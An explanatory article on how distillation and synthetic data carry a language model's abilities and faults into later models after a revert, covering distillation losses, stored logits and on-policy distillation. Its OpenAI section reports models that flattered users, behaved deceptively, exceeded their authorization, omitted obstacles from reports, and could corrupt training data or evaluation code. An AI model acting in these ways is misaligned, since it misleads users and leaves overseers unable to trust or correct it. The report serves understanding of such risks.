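# How Distillation and Synthetic Data Carry a Model's Capabilities into Its Successors

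## What remains when a model is reverted to an earlier checkpoint

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it widely. They have existing models write example answers, worked solutions, exercises and whole collections of text, then train later models on the results. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data, to distinguish it from records of what people wrote or what happened in the world.

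Because of this practice, much of what a model can do exists both in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in the stored text it has produced. Suppose a company finds that its newest model gives users false accounts of what it has done, and goes back to an earlier version. The company may still have the text that the newer model produced. If it trains the earlier version on that text, some of the withdrawn model's ability may come back, along with some of its faults. How much comes back has to be tested, and it depends on how the company built the model and what it kept.

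### How a language model is built

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. For every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 or more, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token fits next. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary, where z_i is the logit of token i. To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

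The logits depend on the model's weights, which start out random and number many billions in a large model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. At a single position, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions.

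Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a good answer. The loss is calculated the same way whether a person or a model wrote the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT, describes the examples at this stage as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so distillation is already part of ordinary training.

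In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answer to a prompt instead of copying an example. A scoring procedure gives the answer a reward, and the training program changes the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. On mathematics or programming problems, a rollout often includes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text the model writes before its answer. The reward can come from a checker that has the correct result, from software tests, from human ratings or from another model. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and notes that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

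RL that rewards only correct solutions has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will need about 1,000 rollouts, on average, to produce its first success.

### Checkpoints, teachers and students

During training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so a large company can store many checkpoints. Loading one restores the model as it was at that moment, and training can continue from there in a new direction. The file may also hold some bookkeeping data for the training program, but it does not hold the text that the model has written.

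In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student is trained on them with SFT. In another form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token the teacher produced. The teacher is often larger than the student, but it does not have to be. After a revert, the later version of a model can teach the earlier one.

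Suppose a developer has a checkpoint, M0, and trains it further, mostly by RL, into a better model, M1. The developer then uses M1 internally to solve problems, grade answers and prepare training data. The generated corpus, C, is everything in storage that M1 wrote, rewrote, selected or scored. Later the developer discovers a fault in M1, discards M1, returns to M0 and trains M0 on C. In that last step, M1 is the teacher and M0 is the student, even if nobody has kept a copy of M1's weights.

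A developer would want to do this because RL is expensive. Take the problem that M0 solves once in 1,000 tries, and suppose M1 solves it seven times in ten. C then probably holds several correct solutions, which remain after the revert. M0 can train on them directly by SFT, without repeating the search done in training M1.

The boundary of C is a little blurred in practice. RL changes the weights continually, so the rollouts from M1's training came from a long series of intermediate versions, and the earliest rollouts will look much like M0's outputs. Counting all of these rollouts as part of C is simplest.

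### What the revert leaves on disk

A weights-only revert consists of loading M0's file in place of M1's and perhaps deleting M1's. Depending on what the developer used M1 for, the following may remain:

- Reasoning traces, from RL and from everyday use. They record the steps as well as the result, so a student can practise the method.
- Filtered answers. M1 answers each question several times, a checker throws out the wrong answers, and the developer keeps the others as SFT examples. Such a set can be more accurate than M1 itself.
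- Stored probabilities or logits for some body of text. These are bulky. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per value, a single token takes 200 kilobytes and a billion tokens take 200 terabytes, which is a good reason to store only the few likeliest tokens at each position.
- Preference labels, which record the answer that M1 judged the better of two. They may contain none of M1's prose.
- Reward models. A reward model is a separate model that learns from preference labels to score answers, so that RL can use the scores. It has weights and a filename of its own, and a developer who deletes every checkpoint of M1 will still have it.
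- Rewritten pretraining text: web pages that M1 has paraphrased, cleaned up or turned into questions and answers. This can be the largest item by far, and it may sit in the same files as text by people.
- Generated tasks, such as exercises, programming problems with their tests, or simulated workplaces for an agent to act in. A task need not include a solution by M1, yet the choice of tasks determines what the next model practises.

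A search for M1's writing would find its traces and answers fairly easily, but it would be much worse at finding data that M1 selected. If M1 decided which human-written pages went into a training set, humans wrote every sentence in that set, and M1 influenced it only by leaving pages out. Deleting the corpus therefore takes more work than deleting the weights.

### The recovered share

To say how far the revert has been undone, one needs three scores on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks:

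recovered share = (score of M0 trained on C − score of M0) / (score of M1 − score of M0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M0 scores 30, M1 scores 70, and M0 scores 62 after training on C. Reverting from M1 to M0 lowers the score by 40 points and retraining recovers 32 of them, so the recovered share is 32/40, or 0.8. The share is 0 if retraining leaves the score unchanged and negative if retraining lowers it.

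The share can also exceed 1. If the retrained model in the example had scored 74, the share would be 44/40, or 1.1. This can happen if a checker removed M1's mistakes from C, because the student then trains on better work than its teacher produced on average.

The share depends on the benchmark as well as the models. Suppose that C consists mostly of short mathematical solutions, and that on a second benchmark, of long multi-step office jobs, M0 scores 10, M1 scores 50 and the retrained M0 scores 18 (again invented). The retrained M0 recovers 8 of the 40 points that M1 gained, a share of 0.2. Averaging the two benchmarks would give 0.5, which doesn't describe the result on either one.

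The share is unreliable when the gap between M0 and M1 is small. On a test of 500 independent questions, a score near 70 per cent has a standard error of about two points. A two-point error in the retrained model's score moves the share by 0.05 if M1 leads M0 by 40 points, but by 0.5 if M1 leads by only four, which makes the result nearly useless.

M0 might have improved with further training on almost any good material, so some of the recovery may not be due to M1. If M0 would reach 45 after equal training on solutions written by people, then 15 of the 32 recovered points did not require M1. The share is still 0.8, because it measures how much of the lost performance the developer regains, whatever the cause. To find out how much of the gain came from M1, an experimenter also has to train M0 on other data and compare the results.

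The same ratio can be calculated for faults. If M0 gives a false report of its work in 2 per cent of tasks, M1 in 12 per cent and the retrained M0 in 5 per cent, then 0.3 of the increase has returned. A developer who discards a capable model for bad conduct wants the ratio to be high for capability benchmarks and near zero for false reports.

### Two withdrawals at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice publicly withdrawn or withheld a model because of how it behaved, and in both cases outsiders learned little about what remained.

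The first case concerned GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025 and found that the new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Monday it began fully reverting to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

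The rollback took the faulty weights out of service, but it could not undo the answers the model had already given or the ratings users had attached to them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of service must have produced a great many answers and ratings. If a later training run rewarded the answers users had liked, it could push the next model towards flattery again. OpenAI did not say in its longer account whether it kept, used or excluded this material, or from which checkpoint it continued training. The rollback is therefore firmly documented only as a change in the version that served the public.

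The second case is closer to the running example, because the company criticized the model's conduct but said it had improved in other ways. In late September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report relaying Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had improved in some respects, including being less prone to avoid tasks. It fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, reported that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous version.

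About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed. Seven weeks, including a pause, is a short time to pretrain a flagship model from scratch, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably started from a base that OpenAI already had. It is harder to say which base, because Bloomberg doesn't report what happened to GPT-6.1's weights or rollouts. GPT-6.2 could be GPT-6.1 with more RL, a new run from an older checkpoint, or an older checkpoint trained partly on GPT-6.1's outputs.

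OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. That statement concerns its weights, but a model can start from random weights and still learn from text that an older model wrote. Statements about a model's ancestry therefore do not settle whether it learned from earlier models.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This behaviour resembles the complaint against GPT-6.1. Reused rollouts could explain the resemblance, but so could similar rewards applied to a similar base model, and we can't tell which from the resemblance alone.

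OpenAI does recognize that one model can affect the next through the data it generates. In a passage on AI self-improvement that thezvi quotes from the card, the company warns that a model could "generate unsuitable training data", alter evaluation code or mislead researchers about experiments. This work may look ordinary, and if it gets past automated checks and human review, it could compromise the research and safety measures OpenAI uses for future models.

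## Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A student can train on the teacher's finished text and also on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. After a revert, though, the developer may no longer have the weights needed to compute those probabilities, and would have only the ones somebody had already saved.

### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation and introduced its usual loss in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A language model picks its next token the same way, from a much longer list.

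"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives a very small probability that the picture shows a garbage truck, and a far smaller one that it shows a carrot. Both answers are wrong, but the ratio of their probabilities contains information about what a BMW looks like that the label "BMW" alone does not.

Probabilities that small have almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore enlarged them by dividing every logit by a temperature, T, before applying the softmax:

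probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T)

Three candidate tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The order stays the same, but the first token goes from about 55 times as likely as the third to about seven times as likely.

Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's probabilities soft targets. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces this sum:

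loss = (1 − λ) × [−log p(correct token)] + λ × T² × [−sum over i of q_i log p_i]

Here q_i is the teacher's probability for token i and p_i is the student's, both at temperature T. The first bracket is the ordinary training loss, which uses the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the correct answers and the soft targets. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much more weight on the soft targets. The factor T² compensates for the temperature, which shrinks the updates from the soft targets by roughly that amount. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

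Soft targets can correct the student's probabilities for tokens the teacher didn't write. Suppose T = 1, the teacher's soft targets for the three tokens are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Training only on the first token, which the teacher wrote, raises its logit and lowers the other two, even though the student's probability for the second is already too low. Training on the soft targets also raises the first logit and lowers the third, but it slightly raises the second.

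Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Distillation therefore removed 72 of the smaller network's 79 extra errors, a recovered share of 0.91. This slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network was trained the first time without any of the usual protections against overfitting, some of which might also have reduced its errors.

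They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognized 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after the experimenters raised its overall tendency to answer "3", which had been far too low. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of 2s, 8s and other digits. Deleting the examples of an ability from a generated corpus may therefore not remove the ability if the corpus includes probabilities.

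A speech recognition experiment in the same paper is closer to the case of a revert, because the student was no smaller than the individual networks that taught it. The averaged predictions of ten networks of identical design were correct for 61.1 per cent of short stretches of sound, compared with 58.9 per cent for a single network. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8 per cent, recovering 0.86 of the gain from averaging.

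### Training on the teacher's text

Most generated corpora contain text but not the teacher's probabilities. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used machine translation to work out how training on a teacher's text relates to training on its probabilities.

Kim and Rush's word-level method applies the distillation loss at each position of a human-written translation. Their sequence-level method aims for the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to each complete translation. The loss is −sum over t of q(t) log p(t), where t runs over every possible translation of the sentence. That sum has too many terms to compute, so Kim and Rush replaced the distribution with a single translation, the best that the teacher could find by beam search, a procedure that extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable. The student then trains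 on this translation with the ordinary loss, as in SFT.

The paper also mentions drawing translations at random from the teacher as an alternative. Averaged over many draws, this gives the same loss as the full distribution, because a token with probability 0.12 turns up in about 12 per cent of the samples from a given context. But few contexts occur twice in a real corpus. A few dozen tokens into an answer, the preceding text is almost always unique, so the student sees one sampled token where soft targets would have given it the teacher's probability for every token.

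In the English–German experiments, the student learned more from the teacher's text than from its probabilities, contrary to what one would expect. The student had 84 million weights and the teacher 221 million. Kim and Rush scored both models by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They generated the translations with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word each time, and with beam search.

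| | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Student without distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student with word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student with sequence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |

For the same pair of models on the same test, the sequence-level student's recovered share is 1.4 with greedy decoding and 0.74 with beam search. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better when it concentrates its limited capacity on the teacher's best answers. Consistent with this, the student's top translation took up 16.9 per cent of its total probability, against 0.9 per cent without distillation. The student also became worse at predicting what human translators write, as its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

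The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of probabilities, because the word-level student trained on the teacher's probabilities for human sentences, while the sequence-level student trained on sentences the teacher generated. Beam search also produces better text than the teacher's ordinary output. But the result shows that a developer can lose little by training without the probabilities, provided the stored answers are good.

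### How good a student a given teacher can make

Distillation in pretraining had improved several families of models, including Google's Gemma, but one group of researchers found that it made models worse. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, set out to predict the result.

The researchers trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, or weights, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one group of runs, they fixed six teachers and varied the student's size and training length. In another, they fixed four student sizes and varied the teachers. They also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. Teacher and student always trained on different parts of the text, and the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1, which had worked best in trials.

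The formula they fitted to these runs predicts the student's loss, L_S, on ordinary text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (L₀ d₁))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × [A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β]^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss on the same kind of text, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants the team estimated from the runs. The predictions came within about 1 per cent of the measured losses.

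The formula leaves out the teacher's size and the amount of its training data because Busbridge and colleagues found that these affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produce equally good students if their losses are equal. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and training would reach the teacher's loss. The middle factors describe how hard the teacher is to copy, and they grow as L_T falls.

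Because of this last property, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the formula and raises the rest. The student's loss falls at first, but beyond a point that depends on the ratio of L_T to L₀, the rest rises faster than the first term falls, and the loss goes up. In the experiments, the mismatch between teacher and student probabilities widened steadily as the teacher improved. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in ability to learn, which covers both what the student's network can represent and what training can find.

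Whether distillation is worth its price depends on which costs one counts. The total computation is roughly

3 F(N_S) D_S + F(N_T) D_S + 3 F(N_T) D_T

where F(N) is the cost of running a model with N parameters on one token, N_T is the teacher's size and D_T the number of tokens it trained on. The terms are the cost of training the student, of computing the teacher's probabilities and of training the teacher. If all three count, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same computation. Nobody should train a teacher just to make one student. If the teacher already exists, distillation wins up to a certain budget, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget ordinary training catches up, because it can reach the best loss that a network of that size allows, whereas a student that copies a teacher usually can't.

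A developer who reverts from M1 to M0 has already trained the teacher, so the last term is zero. If M1's weights still exist, computing its probabilities takes F(N_T) FLOPs per token. Since M1 and M0 are the same size, this adds a third to the compute needed for ordinary training on the same text. If the developer stored the probabilities while M1 was in use, no extra compute is needed to produce them. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as the best case for distillation.

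The capacity gap should also matter less here. M1 has exactly as many weights as M0, so a network of that size can behave like M1. The scaling law doesn't show whether training can get M0 there, because its students started from random weights and it measures loss on web text. M0 starts out well trained and mostly lacks skill that M1 acquired through RL. The law supports the argument about cost but doesn't give a figure for the recovered share.

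### Scoring what the student writes

Both methods described so far train the student on text it didn't write, which causes trouble in long answers. If the student makes an early mistake, it has to continue an argument the teacher would never have begun, and its training data doesn't show how. It then makes more mistakes, which take it even further from what it was trained on.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score text that the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company of that name in October 2025, sets out the procedure:

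1. The student writes a rollout in answer to a prompt. The software records the log-probability, log p, that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the rollout. Because the text already exists, the teacher can process it in a single pass, without writing anything, and this yields its own log-probability, log q, for each of the same tokens.
3. The program gives each token a reward of log q − log p.
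4. An RL update makes the tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. The student then writes new rollouts and the cycle starts again.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.69. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.69. Each token gets its own reward, whereas the usual kind of RL gives the whole rollout a single low reward for a wrong answer, with no indication of where the student went wrong.

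Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The tokens that began the mistaken reasoning received heavy penalties. The wrong final answer received almost none, because the teacher would also have given it a high probability after that reasoning.

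Averaged over the student's own writing, the negative of this reward is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical, and it changes if one swaps them:

forward KL = sum of q_i log(q_i / p_i)

reverse KL = sum of p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Training on soft targets at temperature 1, or on text sampled from the teacher, reduces the forward KL, KL(q‖p), where q is again the teacher's distribution and p the student's. The forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher would produce. The reverse KL, KL(p‖q), weights each token by the student's probability instead, which penalizes the student for producing tokens that the teacher would not.

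The two can rank students differently. For example, a problem might have two equally good opening moves and a bad one, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Suppose the student is too limited to match these and can only spread its probability evenly across the moves or concentrate it on one.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
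| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward KL favours the student that covers both good moves, although it makes the bad one a third of the time, while the reverse KL favours the student that sticks to one good move. The second student is usually preferable for a model that has to solve problems, but it has less variety because it almost never makes the other good move.

The reverse KL is also limited because the teacher can only score what the student writes, so training cannot reinforce an approach that the student never tries. Developers therefore usually start with SFT on the teacher's text, which introduces new material, and then move to on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for the smaller Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which first trained on answers written by larger models. The smaller models then wrote their own answers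 and were trained to match the logits of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimizing KL divergence.

After a revert to M0, if RL had taught M1 to favour methods that M0 already uses occasionally, scoring M0's rollouts with M1's probabilities can make M0 use those methods more often. For M0 to learn anything M1 does that M0 never does, it has to train on M1's stored text first.

### What the method costs

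Thinking Machines Lab reprints the Qwen team's comparison for an 8-billion-parameter student. The first test is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, and the second is GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A GPU hour is one hour of computing on one training processor.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
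| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| the same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| the same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation reached higher scores with a tenth of the compute, but neither total includes training the teacher that distillation requires. The table is therefore fair for a developer who already has a teacher, for example after a revert, but misleading for one who would have to train one.

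Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own software. SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers by a larger model took Qwen3-8B-Base to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then took it to 70 per cent. By extrapolating the earlier trend, the company estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation takes a ninth as much computation as SFT if the teacher's answers already exist, and a thirtieth as much if the teacher still has to generate them. Both figures assume the trend continues well beyond the data, as the company acknowledges, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

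According to a footnote, Thinking Machines Lab planned to use the 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher but used Qwen3-8B instead because the results were slightly better. This is relevant to reverts because Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the base model being taught, and it did at least as well as a teacher four times as large. The company has also distilled a model it had trained by RL back into the base model it started from, which is even closer to a revert.

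### Merging specialists

By 2026 several developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one. They train several copies of one checkpoint, each on a different field such as mathematics, programming or tool use. A single student then writes rollouts in all the fields, and the specialist for each field scores the rollouts in that field. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the companies whose technical reports describe this method.

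The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a model of 250 billion parameters. Its developers compared teacher and student over the whole vocabulary at each token, which gives the student the most information but takes a lot of computing resources. In one possible arrangement, the system has to move the student off the processors at every step, load the teacher, run it, and swap them back. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a way of merging seven specialists that takes fewer resources. The teacher supplied only one number per token, its log-probability for the token that the student had chosen. The developers also switched off the programs that check answers, so the student learned only from the specialists' scores.

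It isn't clear how much the live scoring adds. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which reports a merger of five specialists in models that handle images and text, cites a study in which carefully tuned training on the teachers' text worked as well as live scoring. In the same study, combining the specialists' weights without further training gave most of the improvement.

Some developers also use an old checkpoint as a teacher. According to *Branch and Consolidate*, learning from new teachers can erode what a student already knows, and NVIDIA counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers. Thinking Machines Lab tested a similar method on Qwen3-8B. Training the model on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85 to 79 per cent. Then training it with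 the original Qwen3-8B as teacher raised the score to 83 per cent. The model kept what it had learned from the documents and did slightly better on questions about them.

Reverting M1 is more complicated if it was made by merging specialists, because deleting M1 leaves the specialist teachers in place. Each has its own weights and can score M0's rollouts just as it scored those of the student that became M1. The developer could then rebuild much of M1 without using any text M1 generated. The fault that led to the revert may also have come from one of the specialists, and the rebuilt model would then probably have it too.

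### What can be kept once the teacher is gone

On-policy distillation in its usual form requires the teacher's weights, because the student writes new rollouts at every step and the teacher must score them. Once the weights are deleted, the developer has only the teacher outputs saved beforehand, and the amount depends largely on storage.

Developers avoid keeping a teacher's full logits for long if they can, because they take up so much storage. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, full 16-bit logits take 256 kilobytes for each token of text, or 256 petabytes for a trillion tokens. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens with Meta's Llama 3, which works out at one byte per value.

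Labs that store probabilities therefore usually keep only the most likely tokens at each position. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes several hundred as typical and uses 600. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found published work that kept between 10 and 128. The last three rows of the following table show their figures for Qwen3-8B, which has a larger vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

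| Stored for each token of text | Bytes per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 4 | 4 gigabytes |
| The token and the teacher's log-probability for it | 6 | 6 gigabytes |
| The 256 likeliest tokens with their probabilities | 1,536 | 1.5 terabytes |
| The teacher's final hidden state | 8,192 | 8.2 terabytes |
| All logits | 303,872 | 304 terabytes |

Keeping only the most likely tokens distorts what the student learns. With the probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 from the earlier example, a file that holds only the top two tokens trains the student to give the third a probability of zero. Anshumann and colleagues at Samsung trained small models on web text to measure the effect. Ordinary training gave a loss of 2.81, and distillation from the full probabilities gave 2.75. Distillation from the 12 most likely tokens gave 2.87, which is worse than ordinary training,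 and it took about 300 tokens to come near the full result. The students had become overconfident because they were trained on inflated probabilities for the top tokens and zero for the rest.

A better choice of tokens solves most of this problem. Anshumann and colleagues sampled tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, so unlikely tokens were occasionally included and the sampled probabilities matched the teacher's on average. With about 12 different tokens per position, the loss was 2.75, the same as with the full set. The method also worked when they distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student over 100 billion tokens.

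Khanbayov and Kurban identified a different fault in a common variant, which rescales the stored probabilities of both teacher and student so that each set adds up to 1. The loss then depends only on the ratios among the stored tokens. In one of their examples, a student triples the total probability it gives to tokens outside the stored set, from 0.20 to 0.60, and the loss stays at exactly zero. When they trained a real student this way, that probability drifted away from the teacher's. They found the practical harm smaller than the effect of choosing a different teacher and student, and several other studies have found truncation harmless. A developer with the top hundred tokens from M1 would have less information than M1's full probabilities provide, but a good deal more than its text provides.

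Storing the teacher's hidden state preserves every logit in less space. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes just before the logits, and in Qwen3-8B it has 4,096 entries. Multiplying it by a fixed table of weights, the output matrix, gives every logit. Khanbayov and Kurban report that DeepSeek stores hidden states for this purpose. However, the output matrix is part of the teacher, so thoroughly deleting the teacher would make the stored states harder to use. M0's output matrix might work instead, since M1's began as a copy of it, but one would have to test how closely the results match.

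The smallest useful record of a teacher's probabilities is a single log-probability per token. In *Lightning OPD*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) used this record to carry out on-policy distillation without a live teacher. They first trained a student by SFT on the teacher's text. The student then wrote one answer to each prompt in a set, and the teacher scored all the answers once. Training then used these stored answers, reading the teacher's log q from the file and recomputing the student's log p as the student changed.

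The answers go out of date as the student trains, because it no longer writes quite like the version that produced them. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the updates is zero at the start and that its upper limit grows as the student moves away from where it started. In practice students move little. With Qwen3-32B as teacher and Qwen3-8B-Base as student, AIME 2024 scores rose from 63.7 per cent after SFT to 69.9 per cent with stored scores, against 68.5 per cent with a live teacher. The run with stored scores took 30 GPU hours instead of 120, including 4 for the teacher's scoring.

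A developer who is about to discard M1 could therefore have M0 write answers to a large set of problems, have M1 score each token, and then delete M1 and train M0 on the scores later. The saved file would contain M0's answers and M1's scores, but no text written by M1.

Such a file is unlikely to exist by accident. RL software routinely records log-probabilities, but the logs of M1's training hold M1's scores for its own writing, and on-policy distillation needs M1's scores for M0's writing. It is also less certain that the method works on longer tasks, where one different decision early on leads to situations that none of the stored answers cover. Wu and colleagues tested it on mathematics and programming, and *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has since examined its reliance on fixed rollouts in agentic search, where a model looks for information over many steps.

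If no scores from M1 exist, the developer might train M0 on M1's text and then use another strong model to score M0's rollouts. Wu and colleagues found that this works badly. In their 8-billion-parameter experiments, the best results came when the same model wrote the SFT text and scored the rollouts. When Qwen3-32B wrote the text and QwQ-32B scored the rollouts, the result was 3.7 points lower with live scoring and 6.8 points lower with stored scores. With stored scores, the student ended at about 63.1 per cent, slightly below its score after SFT. A mismatch doesn't always do this much harm. Thinking Machines Lab trained its student on text by QwQ-32B and used a Qwen3 model to score the student's rollouts, and the student still gained 10 points.

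## Learning from a teacher's reasoning traces

Once M1's weights are gone, the reasoning traces it wrote are probably the most valuable text the developer still has. The developer can train M0 on them using only SFT. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training six existing models on the output of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Researchers have since studied what a student learns from a trace and how much of the skill it already had.

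### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5. A textbook might give the solution in one line: 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. In its trace, a reasoning model might instead count 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, add them to get 70, and then try the same method on the numbers from 1 to 10. The method gives 7, but listing the numbers gives only 6, because 10 is a multiple of both. The model then subtracts the ten numbers it counted twice from 70 and gets 60.

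A student model trained on the answer alone has two digits to imitate. Training on the textbook line gives it a formula. Training on the trace also lets it practice testing a method on a small case and responding when the test fails.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and that training on them can hold a model back. They therefore trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and a fixed format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write long traces in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

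These traces can be very long. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average and solved 61.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. Even when Guo and colleagues took GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, its score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. They explain that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas in a long trace the model can return to an earlier step and correct it.

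Traces also help a student trained on its teacher's text recover from its own mistakes, because some traces include a mistake and its correction. But SFT trains the student on every token, so it also trains the student to make the mistakes in those traces.

### From problems to a trained student

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses problems, preferably ones with answers that a program can check.
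2. The teacher writes several traces for each problem. Sampling at a temperature near 1 makes them differ.
3. A checker of the kind used in RL tests each final answer and discards the traces that got it wrong.
4. The student trains by SFT on the remaining examples, each consisting of the problem, the trace and the answer.

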